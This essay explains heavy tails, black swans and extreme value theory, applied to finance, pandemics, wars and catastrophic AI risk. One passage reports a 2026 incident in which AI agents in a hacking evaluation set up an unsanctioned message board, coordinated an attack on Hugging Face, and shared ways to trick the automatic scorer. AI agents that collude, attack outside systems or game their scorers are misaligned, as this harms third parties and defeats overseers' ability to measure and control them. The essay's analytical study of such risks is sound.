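# Fat tails, black swans and tail risk in reasoning about catastrophic AI risk

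## Heavy-tailed distributions and why averages mislead

A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are far more likely than they would be under a normal distribution (the bell curve). It is thin-tailed when the probability of extremes falls so fast that no single observation matters much to the total. Human height is thin-tailed, because the tallest person in a stadium barely changes the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed, because one billionaire in the stadium may own more than everybody else there combined. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few extreme events account for most of the damage, and the average of past losses is a poor guide to future losses. Statisticians, insurers and traders worked this out in their own fields, and some writers on AI safety now apply it to AI. They argue that rare extremes will make up most of the harm from AI, so a history of small incidents is weak evidence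 of safety.

### Cotton prices

The best-known early case comes from finance. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled prices as a random walk, in which successive changes are independent and follow a bell curve. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot tested this model on cotton prices in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), using daily closing prices in New York from 1900 to 1905, a daily index for the United States from 1944 to 1958, and monthly prices from 1880 to 1940.

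For each size of price change, Mandelbrot counted how often the cotton market had moved by more than that, and plotted the frequencies with both axes on logarithmic scales. On such a plot, a bell curve bends downward ever more steeply. The cotton data instead formed nearly straight lines for large changes, as expected under a power law, where the probability of exceeding a large size x falls in proportion to x to the power of minus α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Mandelbrot estimated it at 1.7 for cotton. The daily plots for the years around 1900 and around 1950 had the same shape but were shifted sideways, so price swings had shrunk over half a century without large swings becoming any rarer relative to small ones. Estimates of the variance, the standard measure of spread, kept jumping as more days were added.

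Large price changes usually have an identifiable cause, such as a war or a failed harvest, so economists had been removing those days and modelling the rest. Mandelbrot pointed out that this brings any data closer to a bell curve, because it leaves only "quiet periods". He also pointed out that nothing in the data marks where the outliers begin, so the choice of what to remove is arbitrary.

Mandelbrot's rejection of the bell curve for prices like cotton's has lasted, but his estimate of α has held up less well. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his writing on heavy tails, treats an α of about 3 as the common finding in finance. In *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), he also disputes the family of distributions that Mandelbrot fitted to cotton. Mandelbrot himself acknowledged that many economic series have far fewer outliers and fit Bachelier's model well enough.

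### How fast a tail falls

A pure power law, also known as the Pareto distribution, starts at some minimum size m, and the probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α. Doubling x divides that probability by 2^α, however large x already is. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives an example with α = 2, where each doubling divides the probability by four: if one person in 250 has more than $2 million, then one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million.

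With a bell curve, moving from three to six standard deviations (sigma) above the average divides the probability of a more extreme result by more than a million, and moving from six to twelve divides it by more than 10^23. Unlike a power law, a bell curve makes results beyond a modest distance from the average practically impossible.

When the tail exponent α is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, and when it is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. In that case, Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, every finite sample still has a finite average, but that average varies enormously from one sample to the next and has no stable value to approach. Newman reports the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. His estimates convert to an α of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, and about 2 for earthquakes.

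Some heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws. Newman gives the examples of bird populations, forest fires and the size of people's email address books, which span several orders of magnitude but fit some other curve better. He also notes that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so someone has to judge where the tail begins. The arithmetic below assumes a power law over the whole range.

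If the harm from some class of events follows a power law with α above 1, the worst fraction q of events causes a share q^((α−1)/α) of the total harm. Only a fraction q of events exceed the size m × q^(−1/α), where m is the minimum size, and the share is the harm from those events divided by the total.

| α | Doubling the size divides the probability by | Share of total harm from the worst 1% | Variance |
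|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 2.2 | 53% | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 22% | infinite |
| 2 | 4 | 10% | infinite |
| 3 | 8 | 5% | finite |

The first row is the 80/20 rule, under which 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the exponent that produces this split exactly, α = log 5 / log 4, or about 1.16. At that exponent, the worst 1% of events cause more harm than the other 99% combined, and the worst one in 10,000 cause 28% of all harm.

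The last row shows that the label "heavy-tailed" can mislead. The exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, puts about 5.6% of its total in the top 1%, slightly more than a power law with α = 3. The power law has the larger share further out in the tail, but its top 1% still accounts for only a small part of the total. "Heavy-tailed" therefore covers both cases in which extremes make up most of the total and cases in which they make up a modest part. An argument that extremes will dominate requires a low α or something else with the same effect.

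### Why the sample mean settles slowly

The typical error of an average over n draws from a bell curve shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data. For a power law with tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/n^((α−1)/α). At α = 1.16, halving the error takes about 150 times the data.

The exponent is the same as in the formula for concentration because a sample usually misses the rarest events, which account for much of the mean when the tail is heavy. A sample of 100 events has about a 90% chance of containing none of the worst 0.1%. Under a thin tail, events that rare contribute almost nothing to the mean, but at α = 1.16 they contribute 39% of it. A sample of 100,000 events would most likely still miss the worst one-in-a-million events, which account for about 15% of the mean.

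Taleb measures the problem by how many observations an average needs to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. His figures are 120 for a Student t distribution with α = 3, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and 543 for a one-sided Pareto distribution with the same α. For the "80/20" Pareto, he says it takes more than a billion times as many observations as for the bell curve, and he raises that multiple to 10^11 in his later book.

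The figures for α = 3 look too high. Taleb's test uses the average absolute error of the mean, which cannot exceed the standard deviation divided by the square root of n when the variance is finite. By that bound, 75 observations are always enough for the Student t and 114 for the Pareto. The billion comes from the same approximation, so it is safer to read it as "more than anyone will ever have" than as a measurement. The rate of convergence supports that reading. At α = 1.16, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 million times as much data, compared with 100 times for the bell curve. Averaging can still work at α = 3 with enough data, but it is hopeless when α is near 1.

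Taleb also reports that, in the 80/20 case, 92% of observations fall below the true mean. Most short records of losses will therefore understate the average loss, and a few will greatly overstate it. Taleb recommends estimating α first and deriving the mean from it, since α is easier to estimate accurately than the average. This resembles extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to larger ones not yet seen.

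### Mediocristan, Extremistan and black swans

Taleb uses "Mediocristan" for thin-tailed domains, where no single observation changes the total much, and "Extremistan" for domains where rare events determine the total. In his example, if two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. A disastrous total requires a series of unlucky events in Mediocristan, but usually only one event in Extremistan.

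Under a bell curve, two separate three-sigma events have a chance of 1.8 in a million, while a single six-sigma event has a chance of about one in a billion. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, once the events are large enough, a single event of twice the size is more likely than two separate smaller ones. Classical insurance depends on the bell-curve ordering, which holds in Mediocristan, because an insurer can pool many moderate claims but cannot cover a single claim larger than the pool.

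A black swan is different from a heavy tail, though the two are often discussed together. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines it as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and for which people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the European belief, before the discovery of Australia, that all swans were white.

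The heaviness of a tail is a property of the distribution and does not depend on what anyone knows about it, whereas an event is a black swan only relative to somebody's knowledge. In a footnote to the prologue (*On the Plumage of Birds*) in the later edition, Taleb writes that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon", since the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He calls a large, rare event a grey swan if it is consistent with a model the observer already holds. A great earthquake is a grey swan to a seismologist who uses a power law and a black swan to one who uses a bell curve. On his account, heavy tails make black swans more damaging but do not define them.

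Confusing heavy tails with black swans does some harm in discussions of risk. Data can help determine, even if slowly, whether a tail is heavy, but no data can show that a particular black swan is coming, because a black swan is by definition an event that past evidence did not point to. A catastrophe that people have warned about in print for years could hardly be a black swan to them, however badly it surprised everyone else.

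### What thin-tailed models cost in finance

Relying on the bell curve was costly for banks. Their standard measure of risk was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability. A one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, but it doesn't specify how much more. If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average loss on those bad days is about $11.5 million, so the omission does no harm. If the tail beyond that point is a power law with α = 3, the average is $15 million. With α = 1.16 it is $72.5 million, although the reported value at risk is the same.

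Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates in economics among its partners, was ruined in 1998 after market moves that were all but impossible under its models. Taleb recalls hearing at least two of the partners call what happened a "10 sigma" event. He calculates that a ten-sigma move has a probability of roughly one in 10^23 under a bell curve, but one in 203 under a Student t distribution with α = 2. By Bayes' rule, someone who begins 99.9999% certain that the bell curve is right and then sees one such move should lower their confidence in it to about two in 10^15. The comparison considers only two distributions, one of them very heavy-tailed, but the result hardly depends on that, because almost any alternative would give the move a higher probability than one in 10^23.

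By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that, on a bell curve, a five-sigma day comes once in about 14,000 years of trading and a seven-sigma day once in about three billion. A 25-sigma day comes once in 10^135 years, not once in 100,000 years as commentators had assumed. The paper suggests that incompetence is a likelier explanation than bad luck.

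Dowd and colleagues also anticipate the objection that real losses are heavy-tailed. They dismiss it by arguing that a 25-sigma event would still be impossible in practice even if it were 10^100 times likelier. That is true for the factor they chose, but not for power laws. Under a Student t distribution with α = 3, a 25-sigma day comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but something a bank could plan for.

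A heavy tail alone does not explain "several days in a row", because such a run would still be extremely improbable if the days were independent. Many funds holding similar positions and selling at the same time would account for it. Their losses would be correlated, meaning that they arrive together because they share a cause. The market may also simply have changed. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) describes an equity strategy that lost about 25% in three days that month, a seven-sigma event by the previous year's volatility, and argues that a longer price history would have done little to explain the loss, because markets change. It can be very hard to tell from the data whether the tail was heavy all along or the distribution shifted, and neither is visible in the calm period beforehand.

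By 2008 the losses had spread well beyond hedge funds. Taleb, in *The Fourth Quadrant*, put the banking system's losses at over $1 trillion, more than banks had earned in their entire history. Even if that is an overstatement, decades of steady profits had given a poor estimate of banking's average earnings.

In its 2016 rules on market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days when the loss passes the threshold, so it reflects the size of the losses beyond it. Under value at risk, a bank could take on positions with rare but enormous losses without reporting more risk, provided the losses were rare enough to sit beyond the threshold. The committee also moved the threshold from 99% to 97.5%. For a bank whose losses follow a bell curve, the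 new figure is almost identical to the old one (2.34 sigma against 2.33). With a power-law tail, it is about 10% higher when α = 3 and about 26% higher when α = 2.

Expected shortfall is the better measure, but it is harder to estimate. It is the average loss in the tail, so a bank has to estimate it from the few days with losses that large, and averages converge most slowly in the tail.

### Reading a calm record

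Anyone judging AI by its record so far has the same problem as the bank, but with less data. If harm from AI incidents followed a power law with α = 1.16, the worst 1% of incidents would cause 53% of all the harm. A record of 50 incidents would have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of including none of that worst 1%, so it would probably make AI look safer than it is.

One enormous loss can refute a thin-tailed model. Taleb shows this with the Argentine stock market, where the fall of August 12, 2019 alone was enough to change the estimated tail. But no number of days without a large loss can establish that a tail is thin, which requires understanding the process that produces the losses. Mandelbrot's complaint about quiet periods applies here too, since an analyst who dismisses each serious incident as a special case with its own cause will always be left with a record of mild losses.

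Correlation can hide the risk of a disaster even when each separate loss is small and well understood. Taleb contrasts an epidemic with drownings in swimming pools. Even if the two look equally dangerous to any one person at the start, only the epidemic can suddenly kill a great many people, because each infection raises other people's risk. Similarly, suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure in an automated AI system. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail every year and everyone learns the rate quickly. If all the firms run the same model and the failure comes from a flaw in it, the average is still ten a year, but most years have no failures and occasionally all 1,000 firms fail at once. There is about a 90% chance that the first decade passes without any failures.

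## Whether harm from AI has a heavy tail

AI has so far caused few measured losses, so the case for a heavy tail rests mostly on how AI systems work and how people use them. The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks makes this case in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025).

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks illustrates the effect of one extreme event using a set of mostly small events with a median impact of about 3 and a mean of about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean to about 14 but leaves the median at about 3. If an AI system helped someone develop a biological weapon, that would be an extreme event of this kind, and it could determine the overall effect of deploying AI even if nearly every other use went well.

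*Tail Events and Black Swans*, a page of review questions on the book's website, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark usually can't attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks account for a small share of all victims, and it is easy to guess roughly how many people the next one will hurt. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may do most of the damage, and a guess about the damage from the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude. But Newman found that forest fires do not follow a power law, so knowing that a harm can spread is not enough to determine the shape of its tail.

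To judge whether a new domain has a heavy tail, Hendrycks asks whether one part of the system can rapidly affect many others and whether a single event can trigger a cascade. Both could be true of AI if models come to make decisions throughout society and interact constantly with people and each other. One model's mistake might then lead others to make harmful decisions, for instance about the use of weapons.

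Hendrycks also lists complexity, novelty and accelerating technological change as warning signs. These are reasons to expect surprises, but not necessarily large ones. Novelty matters more for interpreting AI's record so far, because an absence of disasters is evidence of safety only if we would have expected some by now. The argument for a heavy tail depends on the connections, and Hendrycks makes it cautiously, writing that AI "could represent a long-tailed scenario".

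### Copies, cascades and runaway growth

The simplest way for one AI failure to become many is through identical copies of a model, which share the same flaws. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. An update can change every copy of a model on the same day, which can't happen with human employees. Ordinary software already fails this way. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in losses for the United States alone.

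Copying makes losses correlated, but the number of copies still limits the damage. Interconnection removes that limit, because a failure can spread to systems that do not share the original flaw. If each failure causes R further failures on average, the average cascade contains 1/(1−R) failures, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. In the standard model, cascade sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2 when R is exactly 1, which is heavy enough for an infinite mean. When R is slightly below 1, they follow the same power law up to a cutoff, at roughly 200 failures for R = 0.9 and 20,000 for R = 0.99. A modest increase in connectedness can therefore make huge cascades possible while most incidents remain small.

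Interdependence can reduce small fluctuations in a system while raising the chance of catastrophic failure, according to *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019). A more connected system may therefore look safer for a while.

Feedback can also produce a power law if harm keeps growing until somebody stops it. Suppose the harm from an incident doubles at regular intervals, and operators have a constant chance per hour of catching it. The final sizes then follow a power law whose exponent α is the doubling time divided by the time operators take to catch half of the live incidents. If harm doubles every two hours and operators catch half of the live incidents each hour, α is 2. If harm doubles every hour and operators need two hours to catch half, α is 0.5. Faster detection makes the tail thinner and also reduces the average loss.

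Both models are simple, and there are no good general estimates of R, the doubling time, or the detection time for AI. All three will change as companies add safeguards or connect more systems.

### Perrier's threshold model

Harm might also jump once a system crosses some critical point. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a heavy tail from this idea using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change gradually.

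In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state while a control parameter c is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state. The loss depends on the size of the jump. c varies at random and has some chance of crossing the threshold. It might represent computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks, but Perrier regards the right choice as an open question.

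According to Perrier's theorem, the probability of a loss above y equals the probability that c passes the threshold by at least some margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an extreme loss would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all. Perrier also concludes that losses have a tail like a power law.

The proof does not work as written because it combines two incompatible cases. In one, the loss grows in proportion to z^k, where z is the margin past the threshold. A larger loss then requires a larger margin, not a shrinking one. The loss has a power-law tail if c has one, and it is bounded if c is bounded.

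In the other case, the loss is unlimited at the threshold and falls beyond it in proportion to z^(−k). This gives a power law with α = 1/k, even when c is bounded. But the worst losses come from values of c within the margin, whereas in the theorem they come from values beyond it. The model also assumes that barely crossing the threshold is worse than going far past it, which is odd for computing power or autonomy.

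A separate problem is that Perrier's working example has no jump from safety to catastrophe. It describes the system by the potential x³ − cx, which has no stable state when c is below zero and one when c is above zero. That state moves smoothly away from the origin as c increases.

A threshold can still make a risk serious without producing a heavy tail. If every crossing caused the same enormous loss, the distribution would have only two values, zero and that loss. A threshold produces a heavy tail only with a further assumption about how the losses vary.

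Another paper by Perrier, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), openly makes such an assumption. It takes a distribution estimated from ordinary warehouse robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both ε and the heaviness of the added tail, then revise them as data arrive. This is a reasonable way to explore what a heavy tail would imply, but it gives no evidence that AI harm has one.

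### Rare failures behind good averages

In machine learning, "the long tail" often refers to the many unusual situations that a system rarely meets. A model that answers 99.9% of test questions correctly will still fail about 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. These failures may cluster in situations that the test barely covered, so the average score is a poor measure of them. Components can also interact badly, and a system with 100 components has about 1.2 billion possible groups of six, too many for engineers to check one by one.

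A long list of rare failures produces a heavy tail of losses only when some of those failures are extremely harmful. If every failure wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, the total time lost may be large, but no single failure will account for most of it.

If harm from AI has a heavy enough tail, fixing problems as they come up can give a false sense of progress. Suppose harm follows a power law with α = 1.16 and developers eliminate the mildest 95% of incidents. The remaining 5% cause 66% of the original harm, compared with 14% if α were 3. Eliminating the mild incidents also removes most of the warnings developers could learn from.

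This calculation assumes that mild and severe incidents have different causes, which is often false. Small and large forest fires can both start from a dropped cigarette, so preventing 95% of ignitions would prevent about 95% of the harm, however heavy the tail. Fixing common failures in AI helps prevent disasters to the extent that the two share causes. A bug that corrupts one file might also corrupt a hospital's records. An AI system that deliberately behaved well until it could do serious harm would be different, because fixing its everyday mistakes would not change its aims.

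A more capable model may also generalise better, handling unusual situations that nobody has specifically prepared it for, much as a competent person does. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so a very long list of rare situations is an obstacle that can be overcome. But the damage from one crash is limited, which makes driving an easier case than one where a single failure could be irreversible.

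### Limits on losses

A common reply to heavy-tail arguments is that real losses have a limit. An insurer cannot owe more than the sum of its policy limits, and a car cannot kill more people than are near it. No real distribution of losses therefore has an infinite mean. A power law that fits every loss seen so far may also stop holding just above the largest of them.

A limit on the harm one event can cause makes more difference the closer it is to ordinary losses. At α = 1.16, the worst 1% of events cause 53% of the harm if there is no limit. Their share falls to 20% if no event can cause more than 100 times the smallest loss, to 34% if the limit is 1,000 times, and to 48% if it is a million times.

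So the reply is strong for a single car but weak for society as a whole. If the smallest incident kills one person and the largest could kill all eight billion, the worst 1% of incidents would still cause 52% of the deaths. Economic losses can also be very large. Trout and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about $150 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. A limit on harm to society guarantees that the average harm is finite, but extreme events could still account for much of that average.

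### Incidents so far

Trout and colleagues compare how fast AI incidents and AI use grew between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index combines a public database, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The decline held in 44 of the 45 variations that left out one or two of the data series.

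The direction is probably right, but the ratio is not a failure rate. It comes from three annual data points, and the index counts misuse that companies blocked together with harms that occurred. Businesses also have reasons to keep their failures quiet. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that the ratio does not bear on the distribution of losses, which could have a heavy or a thin tail even if the rate is falling.

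Trout and colleagues cite a series of cases as evidence that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. Families have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

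Losses can grow without the tail becoming heavier. More incidents produce a larger maximum loss even when nothing else changes. At α = 1.16, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss about three times as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger, but Trout and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, and some of the losses are only alleged. People are also giving AI more consequential work, which could raise small and large losses in the same proportion and leave α unchanged. The cotton prices Mandelbrot studied shifted in this way between 1900 and 1950. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody makes much effort to control the extremes.

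An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence of correlation. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which were each supposed to work alone. According to the evaluator METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

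*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the behaviour spread. One agent set up the board after concluding that it could not complete its task legitimately, and more than 50 others had posted there within a few hours. Another agent later found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours. Most of the activity came from a single internal model. Agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

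To anyone who treated the agents as independent, it would have seemed practically impossible for 700 of them to join one attack. The incident involved copies of one model and a channel through which a discovery could spread. It did not cause a catastrophe. The investigators did not examine the extent of the security compromise, so their findings do not measure the loss.

Neither source can establish a power law, because that would take many losses measured in the same unit and spread over several orders of magnitude. Trout and colleagues have a ratio of two indices and a handful of cases, and the Hugging Face attack is one event, however many agents took part. More incidents would help, but Hendrycks warns that most new observations in a heavy-tailed domain are small and reveal little about the extremes.

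### Catastrophes that people expect

Writers on AI risk often call an AI catastrophe a black swan. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, uses the term for catastrophic tail events in general, such as COVID-19. Kolt argues that policymakers should prepare for broad, long-term risks from AI as well as present problems such as biased lending algorithms. An AI catastrophe arguably would not fit Taleb's definition of a black swan, because people have been predicting one for decades.

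Hendrycks avoids the objection by defining a black swan more loosely, as a tail event that most people did not see coming. COVID-19 qualifies even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. An AI catastrophe might also qualify, although the warnings are now so widely known that it could fall outside even this definition. Taleb's "grey swan" is a more accurate term for the familiar scenarios.

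Calling an AI-assisted biological attack a black swan makes it sound less preventable than it is. Nobody can build a specific defence against a danger that nobody has imagined, but governments can prepare for this one. The claim that AI harm is heavy-tailed does not depend on which label is used.

Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, object that the term "tail risk" is far too mild. They expect superhuman AI to end in disaster by default, which would make disaster the most likely outcome rather than a tail event. Part of the disagreement comes from what people are counting. If each incident has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, catastrophes are rare among incidents, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 independent incidents is 63%. This calculation does not address Yudkowsky's argument, which is about how a particular kind of system would behave,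 not the odds over many incidents. Anyone who accepts his argument already thinks disaster is probable and so has little use for the statistics of rare events.

### Harm that builds up gradually

The worst outcome might also happen without any single extreme event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" route to existential catastrophe, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Some of the dangers that concern Kolt, such as distorted social values and unstable political institutions, could easily develop this way, and a search for enormous incidents might miss them.

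If the smaller harms are independent and add up, the total can be terrible without a heavy tail, and the average predicts it well. If each harm makes the next one worse, this feedback makes a heavy tail possible again. Hendrycks allows for both kinds of catastrophe. He describes complex systems that "drift into failure" through many minor events, and he counts the internet as a tail event although it took decades to spread.

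Almost any large change becomes a tail event if the analyst can treat decades of development as one event. Anyone testing for a heavy tail therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a single event. For gradual harm, tracking the condition of the institutions at risk may be more useful than tracking the size of each incident.

### Unpredictability as a reason not to worry

Taleb argues that future technologies are hard to predict because predicting one in detail nearly amounts to inventing it. A Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel would already know how to build one. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length from a video in which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi draws a reassuring conclusion from a similar premise. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to perform to build machines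 smarter than people, so the idea that machines will soon do it is pure speculation. Hattiangadi concludes that there is "no rational basis" for worrying about AI becoming smarter than us.

Häggström, who works at the same Stockholm institute, replies that nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so it would rule out concern about any technology that does not yet exist. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. By Hattiangadi's standard, Szilard and Einstein would have had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in 1939, because nobody had built one.

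Trial and error, the alternative to foresight, has mostly served people well because others can learn from an inventor's fatal mistake. Häggström points out that this method fails if the first mistake with superintelligent AI kills everyone.

The reply refutes a blanket dismissal of the danger, but it does not show that the danger is likely. Hattiangadi could still be right that superhuman AI will not arrive by 2030, and our inability to describe a technology is not evidence that it is coming. Häggström looks for that evidence in technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development.

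## Estimating the probability and size of extreme events

Extreme value theory uses the largest past losses rather than the average loss, because averages converge slowly when the tail is heavy. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes, which have to hold back the highest water.

### Fitting a curve to the worst pandemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the theory to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million.

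They began by choosing a threshold of 200,000 deaths and setting aside the epidemics below it, which left 25. The choice of threshold is always a compromise. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, hardly any data remain.

Next they fitted a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those 25 death tolls exceeded the threshold. Under this distribution, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than w is

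(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies using this curve. For a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, which makes α about 0.62, and σ at about 1.2 million deaths.

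The last step is to extend the curve beyond the data. The curve gives an epidemic above the threshold about a 5% chance of killing more than 100 million people, which fits the record, in which only the Black Death did so. It also gives about a 1% chance of more than a billion deaths, which no epidemic has caused. The 1% figure is very uncertain. With σ held fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error (0.52) reduces it to 0.2%, and raising ξ by the same amount increases it to 2.9%.

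If a generalised Pareto distribution describes the tail, raising the threshold changes σ but not ξ, so raising it is a useful check. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same epidemics with a simple power law and found that α kept rising with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to a higher value at 350,000. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, would produce the same rise. It is heavy-tailed but not a power law, and its mean is always finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from a log-normal, they looked just like the real ones.

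Corral is right that the data do not establish a power law, but the choice of curve has a limited effect on predictions of disasters. For an epidemic that has killed more than 1,000 people, Corral's log-normal implies about a 0.25% chance of a billion deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb's curve implies about 0.38%. The small number of large epidemics creates more uncertainty than the choice between the two curves.

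### The limit set by world population

An α of 0.62 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because a pandemic cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescale the death tolls so that the world population maps to infinity, fit the curve to the rescaled numbers, and then convert back. The rescaling hardly changes the death tolls of past epidemics. With a population of 7.7 billion, 100 million deaths become about 101 million, but 7 billion become about 18 billion.

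Converting back gives a finite average, called the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data. For pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, while the plain average of the recorded pandemics is 13.9 million.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, had already applied this method to 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 and found an α of about 0.63. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 18 million.

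Old death tolls are often little more than guesses. Historians put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb tested how much gaps in the record matter by repeatedly leaving out up to 10% of the larger conflicts at random. α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of the trials.

A bigger problem is that they scaled every death toll to the population of 2015, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts as 72 million deaths. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, for which there is little evidence. Scaling also makes old wars look worse, which tends to create an apparent decline in violence.

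### Wars between states and terrorist attacks

Clauset used unscaled battle deaths from 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he estimated α at about 0.53. If the underlying risk has stayed constant, there is a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War.

The historical record is too short to show whether the risk of large wars has fallen since 1945, as many scholars think it has. Only five wars with more than about 27,000 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But Clauset found that a process with constant risk would produce such a quiet period 62% of the time. The quiet would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant. These results don't show that peace efforts have failed.

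Terrorism has a thinner tail. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found an α of about 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000, almost six times as many as the next largest. They excluded the September 11 attacks, fitted several curves to the rest, and estimated that an attack at least that large had an 11–35% chance of happening during the period, so it was not a statistical anomaly. The estimate assumes that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned this assumption when the paper appeared.

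### Why the curve may not extend to extinction

Clauset and Woodard had to extrapolate by a factor of six in death toll. Extrapolating from the Black Death to the death of everyone alive today requires a factor of about 60, and there are no data on what happens near that upper limit.

The answer then depends largely on how the limit is treated. For example, the chance that a pandemic above Cirillo and Taleb's threshold leaves fewer than 10,000 people alive is about one in 1,500 with their estimates of ξ and σ and their way of stretching the scale. It is about one in 400 million if the curve is instead cut off at the world population, and about one in 300 if every death toll beyond the world population counts as everybody dying. All three versions fit the recorded pandemics about equally well, so we cannot use the historical record to choose among them.

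Large events may also have different causes from small ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how the number of battle deaths changes from one year of a war to the next. A tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. But civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, and a curve fitted to small civil wars would miss this tendency. Wars between states had a persistent risk of escalating further.

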